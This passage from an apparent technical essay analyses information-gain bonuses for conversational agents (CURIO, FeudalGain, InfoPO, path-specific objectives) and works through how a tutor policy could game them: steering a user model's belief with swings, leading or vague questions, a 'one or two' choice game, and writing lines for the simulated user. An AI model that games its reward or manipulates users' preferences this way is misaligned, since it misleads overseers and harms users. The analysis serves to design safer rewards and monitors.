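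A stricter rule would give the user model only the student's words. A teacher could then write eleven sentences about building things without changing the model's belief. No one appears to have tested this rule on an information-gain bonus, so its benefit is also an inference.

The published DiffEnt conversation shows one way the rule could fail. The teacher's first message, written before the student has said anything, includes the line "I prefer interactive learning!", which reads like a student's reply. Wan and colleagues note that the policy sometimes writes lines on behalf of the simulated user. A filter that relied on speaker labels in the text could let such lines through, so the training program should record which model produced each line.

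The rule also discards useful context, including the question needed to interpret answers like "yes" and "the second one." CIGAsk's comparison avoids this by keeping the question, but it would still count a polite "yes" to a leading question as evidence.

A designer can also restrict the user model's answers. In Exercise Recommendation, the model answers "true", "false" or "unknown" to five questions about the user, such as whether the person has a physical limitation. Fixed formulas then convert the answers into probabilities for the eight strategies, using a preset estimate for anything unknown. Praise for team sports can affect the result only by changing one of the five answers. In Education Dialogue, the user model has to choose between two styles and cannot answer "unknown".

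These all-or-nothing answers cause a different problem for InfoGain. If the user model infers that the user has a physical limitation, the probabilities of six strategies drop to exactly zero. If that inference is later reversed, their probabilities rise above zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The published code for the user model does not guard against this, so a designer would have to smooth the probabilities before computing the bonus.

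### Several user models and firmer simulated users

Using several user models could make the measurement harder to manipulate, depending on how their bonuses are combined. Suppose the tutor makes one of three user models swing from 90% to 10% while the other two stay still. The average bonus is 0.586 nats, still more than the bonus for the first honest answer. Using the smallest bonus, which is zero here, would remove the reward for this manipulation, but one unresponsive model could then cancel the reward for every good question.

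This proposal is also an inference, and the models might not fail independently. Models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes, and the policy would earn its bonus by finding them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. It may be safer to use a second user model only as a monitor, with no effect on the reward. If the two models agree early in training and disagree later, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first one.

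Making simulated users hold to their preferences would remove another source of false evidence. The Exercise Recommendation prompt includes an instruction for the simulated customer to stick to the backstory, while the Education Dialogue prompt gives the student a preference but no instruction to defend it. Wan and colleagues report steering only in Education Dialogue, but the missing instruction may not be the reason, because the two also have different task rewards.

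UserGym, one of the benchmarks in *InfoPO*, has simulated users who reveal information gradually, resist persuasion and avoid inventing facts. When the stronger GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user at test time, the trained agent's average score rose from 0.173 to 0.215 on a customer-service benchmark but only from 0.552 to 0.558 on UserGym. *InfoPO* suggests that stronger models follow UserGym's rules more faithfully, which can make its tasks harder. If so, how well a simulated user resists persuasion depends on the model as well as the prompt. Even if a simulated student resists persuasion, the teacher can still influence a user model that also reads the teacher's lines.

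### A bonus for questions only

In Education Dialogue, the teacher could earn the bonus with any sentence, including sentences meant to teach. *What Does the User Want?* (Geishauser, Hu and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced FeudalGain, a dialogue system that gives the bonus only for actions that seek information. FeudalGain helps people find a restaurant or a laptop. It chooses each action from a fixed list, and another component puts the action into words. A belief tracker keeps a probability distribution for each detail the user might care about, such as the price range.

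The agent has two policies. The general policy can give information, end the conversation or pass the turn to the information policy, which can only ask about a detail, confirm it or offer a choice of values. The general policy learns from the task reward, which is −1 for each turn and 20 for success, while the information policy learns only from the bonus.

An earlier version trained both the information policy and the general policy on the task reward, which could penalize good questions. In Geishauser and colleagues' example, the information policy asks for the price range and confirms the answer. The general policy then says goodbye without giving the address the user wanted. Under the task reward, the information policy gets −1 for each of its two sensible questions.

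The bonus is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old distribution p and the new one q:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

With base-2 logarithms, this divergence is always between 0 and 1. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it, and it stays finite when a probability rises from zero. The information policy receives a reward of 1 if the divergence is at least 0.2 and −1 otherwise, which worked better than using the divergence itself as the reward. In the restaurant example, the two questions produce divergences of 1.0 and 0.22, so each receives a reward of 1.

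The formula alone would not prevent manipulation. The tutor's first honest answer, which moves the belief from 50% to 90%, has a divergence of 0.147 and would receive a reward of −1. A swing from 90% to 10% has a divergence of 0.531 and would receive a reward of 1. The conversation with nine swings would therefore receive a total reward of 8.

FeudalGain's protection comes from its other parts. The information policy cannot choose its own wording, and its bonus depends only on the detail it asked about. Geishauser and colleagues restrict the bonus to that detail because users sometimes volunteer information, and an unrelated action would otherwise get the credit. The information policy also cannot prolong the conversation, because the general policy decides when to ask and loses 1 point of reward for every turn.

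FeudalGain reportedly achieved the best results in 14 of 18 simulated environments, which covered three subject areas and six levels of difficulty. After 400 training conversations, its average success rate was 89.2%, compared with 83.0% for STRAC-S, the leading system trained on the same amount of data. After 4,000 conversations, the gap had narrowed, with success rates of 94.4% for FeudalGain and 92.5% for STRAC-S.

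They also ran a trial with people, collecting 400 conversations with FeudalGain and 400 with a version of the earlier system that lacked the bonus. Users judged 71% of the FeudalGain conversations successful, compared with 43% for the other system, and FeudalGain's conversations took 6.5 turns instead of 8.1. These results are better evidence of usefulness than any simulated score, but weaker evidence of safety, because both systems had trained on only 200 conversations and had little time to discover an exploit.

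Deng and colleagues use a similar division with language models. The agent that does the task stays fixed, and only the questioner learns from the bonus. When they paired the trained questioner with five agents, the average success rate was 27.3%, compared with 23.6% without questions, and tasks took only 0.3 more steps. The benefit of training varied by agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 39.6% with an untrained questioner and 39.7% with the trained one.

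A designer could split CURIO's tutor in the same way, using one model to ask questions and another to teach. The teaching model would get no bonus for steering the belief, but the questioning model could still ask leading questions.

### Scoring the next action instead of a belief

InfoPO has no user model. It measures how much a reply matters by how much it changes what the agent does next:

1. The agent asks a question, the user replies, and the agent takes its next action.
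2. The training program computes how likely the policy was to produce that action, token by token, given the whole conversation.
3. It replaces the reply with "No information found." and scores the same action again.
4. The question earns the average difference in log probability per token.

In symbols, for a next action of L tokens y₁ to y_L that follows the conversation h:

r = (1/L) Σ [ln π(y_k | h, reply, earlier tokens) − ln π(y_k | h, masked reply, earlier tokens)]

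If the reply raises the probability of every token from 30% to 60%, the question earns ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The program scores words the agent has already written, so it needs no extra conversations. Training still took about 1.6 times as long on average.

InfoPO runs five attempts at each task and standardises both the bonuses and the task outcomes within that group. It then adds them:

A = A_task + β · g · A_info, with g = 1 / (1 + e^(σ/T))

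Here σ is the standard deviation of the task outcomes, and the designer sets β and T. If all five attempts in a group get the same outcome, σ is zero, the task reward provides no learning signal, and g is at its maximum of 0.5. Early in training, this happened in about a third or more of the groups on two benchmarks and in over three quarters on the third. As the outcomes within a group begin to differ, σ rises, g falls and the bonus shrinks.

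How far the bonus fades depends on T. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. With T = 0.5, the setting for the programming benchmark, g falls only to 0.27, so the bonus keeps more than half of its full weight. With T = 0.05, the setting for the customer-service benchmark, the bonus practically disappears.

*InfoPO* compares the method with three other reinforcement learning methods: RAGEN, Search-R1 and UserRL. UserGym contains eight interactive tasks, ColBench tests programming with incomplete instructions, and τ²-Bench tests customer service. For each benchmark, the table gives the best result among the three alternatives.

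| Model | Benchmark | InfoPO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | UserGym, average score | 0.552 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ColBench, programs passing every test | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | τ²-Bench, success rate | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | UserGym, average score | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-4B | ColBench, programs passing every test | 43.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | τ²-Bench, success rate | 16.7% | 15.2% |

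The paper reports an overall gain of 14% to 16%. Compared with the best alternative for each model, the average score was 11% higher with Qwen2.5-7B and 16% higher with Qwen3-4B. The gain is clearest in programming and small in customer service.

InfoPO's bonus did little by itself. Trained without the task reward, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.319, slightly below its untrained score of 0.326, while the full method reached 0.481. IGPO's information reward was more useful on its own, perhaps because it is tied to a known answer, whereas InfoPO rewards any change in the next action. InfoPO's results were stable when the bonus weight β was between 0.1 and 0.5 but much worse at 2.0.

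### Whether vague questions inflate the bonus

An agent might exploit InfoPO by asking questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which draw long replies and change its next action without supplying the missing fact. An appendix to *InfoPO* tests for this. For the analysis only, the researchers labelled a question "targeted" if it asked for at least one predefined detail, such as an order number, and "generic" if it was a broad opener. They then compared the full method with a version without the gate g.

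| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest bonus | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among those turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average bonus for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average bonus for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and bonus | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Targeted minus generic bonus, at similar response lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
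| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

The comparison at similar lengths checks whether targeted questions earn more only because they lead to longer responses. With the gate, their advantage grows from 0.156 to 0.319 after matching for length, so length does not explain it. Without the gate, targeted questions have no advantage before or after matching, and conversations become longer.

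Both versions use the same bonus formula, so the formula does not reliably favour specific questions. The policy that earns the bonus also measures it, and the two versions trained different policies. The gate appears to help by keeping the policy focused on the task. It would help less in Education Dialogue, where the task reward ignores the student's style and focusing more on the task would reduce personalisation.

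Another analysis, on τ²-Bench, labelled actions by quality. Good actions earned an average bonus of 0.380, while meaningless ones, including repeated questions, earned 0.017. This is some evidence that the agent could not benefit from simple repetition. Neither analysis checked for leading questions or attempts to change what the user wants.

### Manipulating an action shift

InfoPO prevents one form of manipulation. The tutor's own message appears in both versions of the conversation, so the tutor gets no bonus for announcing that the student loves hands-on work unless the student's reply then changes what the tutor does.

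The tutor can still earn the bonus another way, without learning anything lasting about the student. For example, it could ask the student each turn to pick "one" or "two", then tell a story for "one" and run an activity for "two". The student picks at random. If the tutor follows the choice 99% of the time but would choose at random after a masked reply, a one-token action earns an average of 0.637 nats. Ten such turns earn 6.4 nats.

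Honest learning about a fixed user type is limited by how much uncertainty there is to remove. That limit does not apply here, because every new action brings new uncertainty. The tutor does not have to deceive anyone, because the reply does determine the next action, although it is irrelevant to the student's preference.

The placeholder can also inflate the expected bonus. *InfoPO* proves that this bonus equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, but the proof compares the action with the policy's average behaviour over all possible replies. The method instead compares it with the policy's behaviour after "No information found." Before averaging over tokens, this substitution adds the KL divergence between the two behaviours, which is never negative.

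Suppose every student says "yes" to "Shall we begin?" The reply is certain in advance, so it carries no information. But if the tutor starts the lesson 90% of the time after "yes" and 30% of the time after the placeholder, and takes the same alternative action the rest of the time, the question earns an average bonus of 0.794 nats. The researchers tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average bonus stayed within 7% of its value with the default placeholder. This shows that the placeholder's exact wording matters little, but it does not rule out that the bonus rewards predictable replies.

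A second theorem in the paper shows that success requires a minimum amount of information. With two equally likely types, an agent needs at least 0.368 nats to be right 90% of the time. But an agent can collect far more than the minimum and still fail, as the tutor with the "one or two" game would.

### Removing reward that flows through the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's reason for influencing the user. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's preferences are a typical example. They draw a diagram with an arrow for every causal influence. If a path leads from the agent's action to the delicate part and on to the reward, the agent can have an incentive to control that part.

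A path-specific objective cuts this path when it computes the reward. It scores an action by the return that action would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. The designer can simulate a default policy, use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold that part at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a default policy the most principled option.

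In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It avoids using the person's position as a means to its goal, but doesn't try to keep that position the same.

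They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But interests still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it.

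Farquhar and colleagues show that using a frozen model of a person's preferences is a special case of this method, because it holds the delicate part at its starting value. CURIO's fixed label does much the same for the student's preference. In the earlier ten-lesson example, scoring by the original preference removed the tutor's reason to convert the student.

Applying the method to the bonus itself is harder. If the designer holds the belief fixed, the bonus disappears, because it rewards changes in belief. The designer has to separate three ways in which the tutor's message can change the belief:

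- The user model reads the message itself as evidence. Hiding the tutor's words would block this path.
- The message changes the student's preference, which then affects later replies. A simulated student with a fixed preference would block this one.
- The message draws a reply that reveals the preference, which is what the bonus should reward.

A leading question affects the student's reply through the same causal path as a neutral one. Its wording changes the reply without changing the student's preference. Removing the arrow from the tutor's message to the reply would remove this pressure, but it would also remove the useful evidence. To separate the two, the designer would need to know how the same student would have answered a neutral question.

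Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions. In simulation, a designer can restart the conversation with the same student and a default tutor, although a language model playing the student may answer differently by chance. With a real student, the designer sees only one version of the conversation. The designer must also choose what the default tutor does, and a tutor that reads from a textbook would leave the student with different preferences than one that asks neutral questions.
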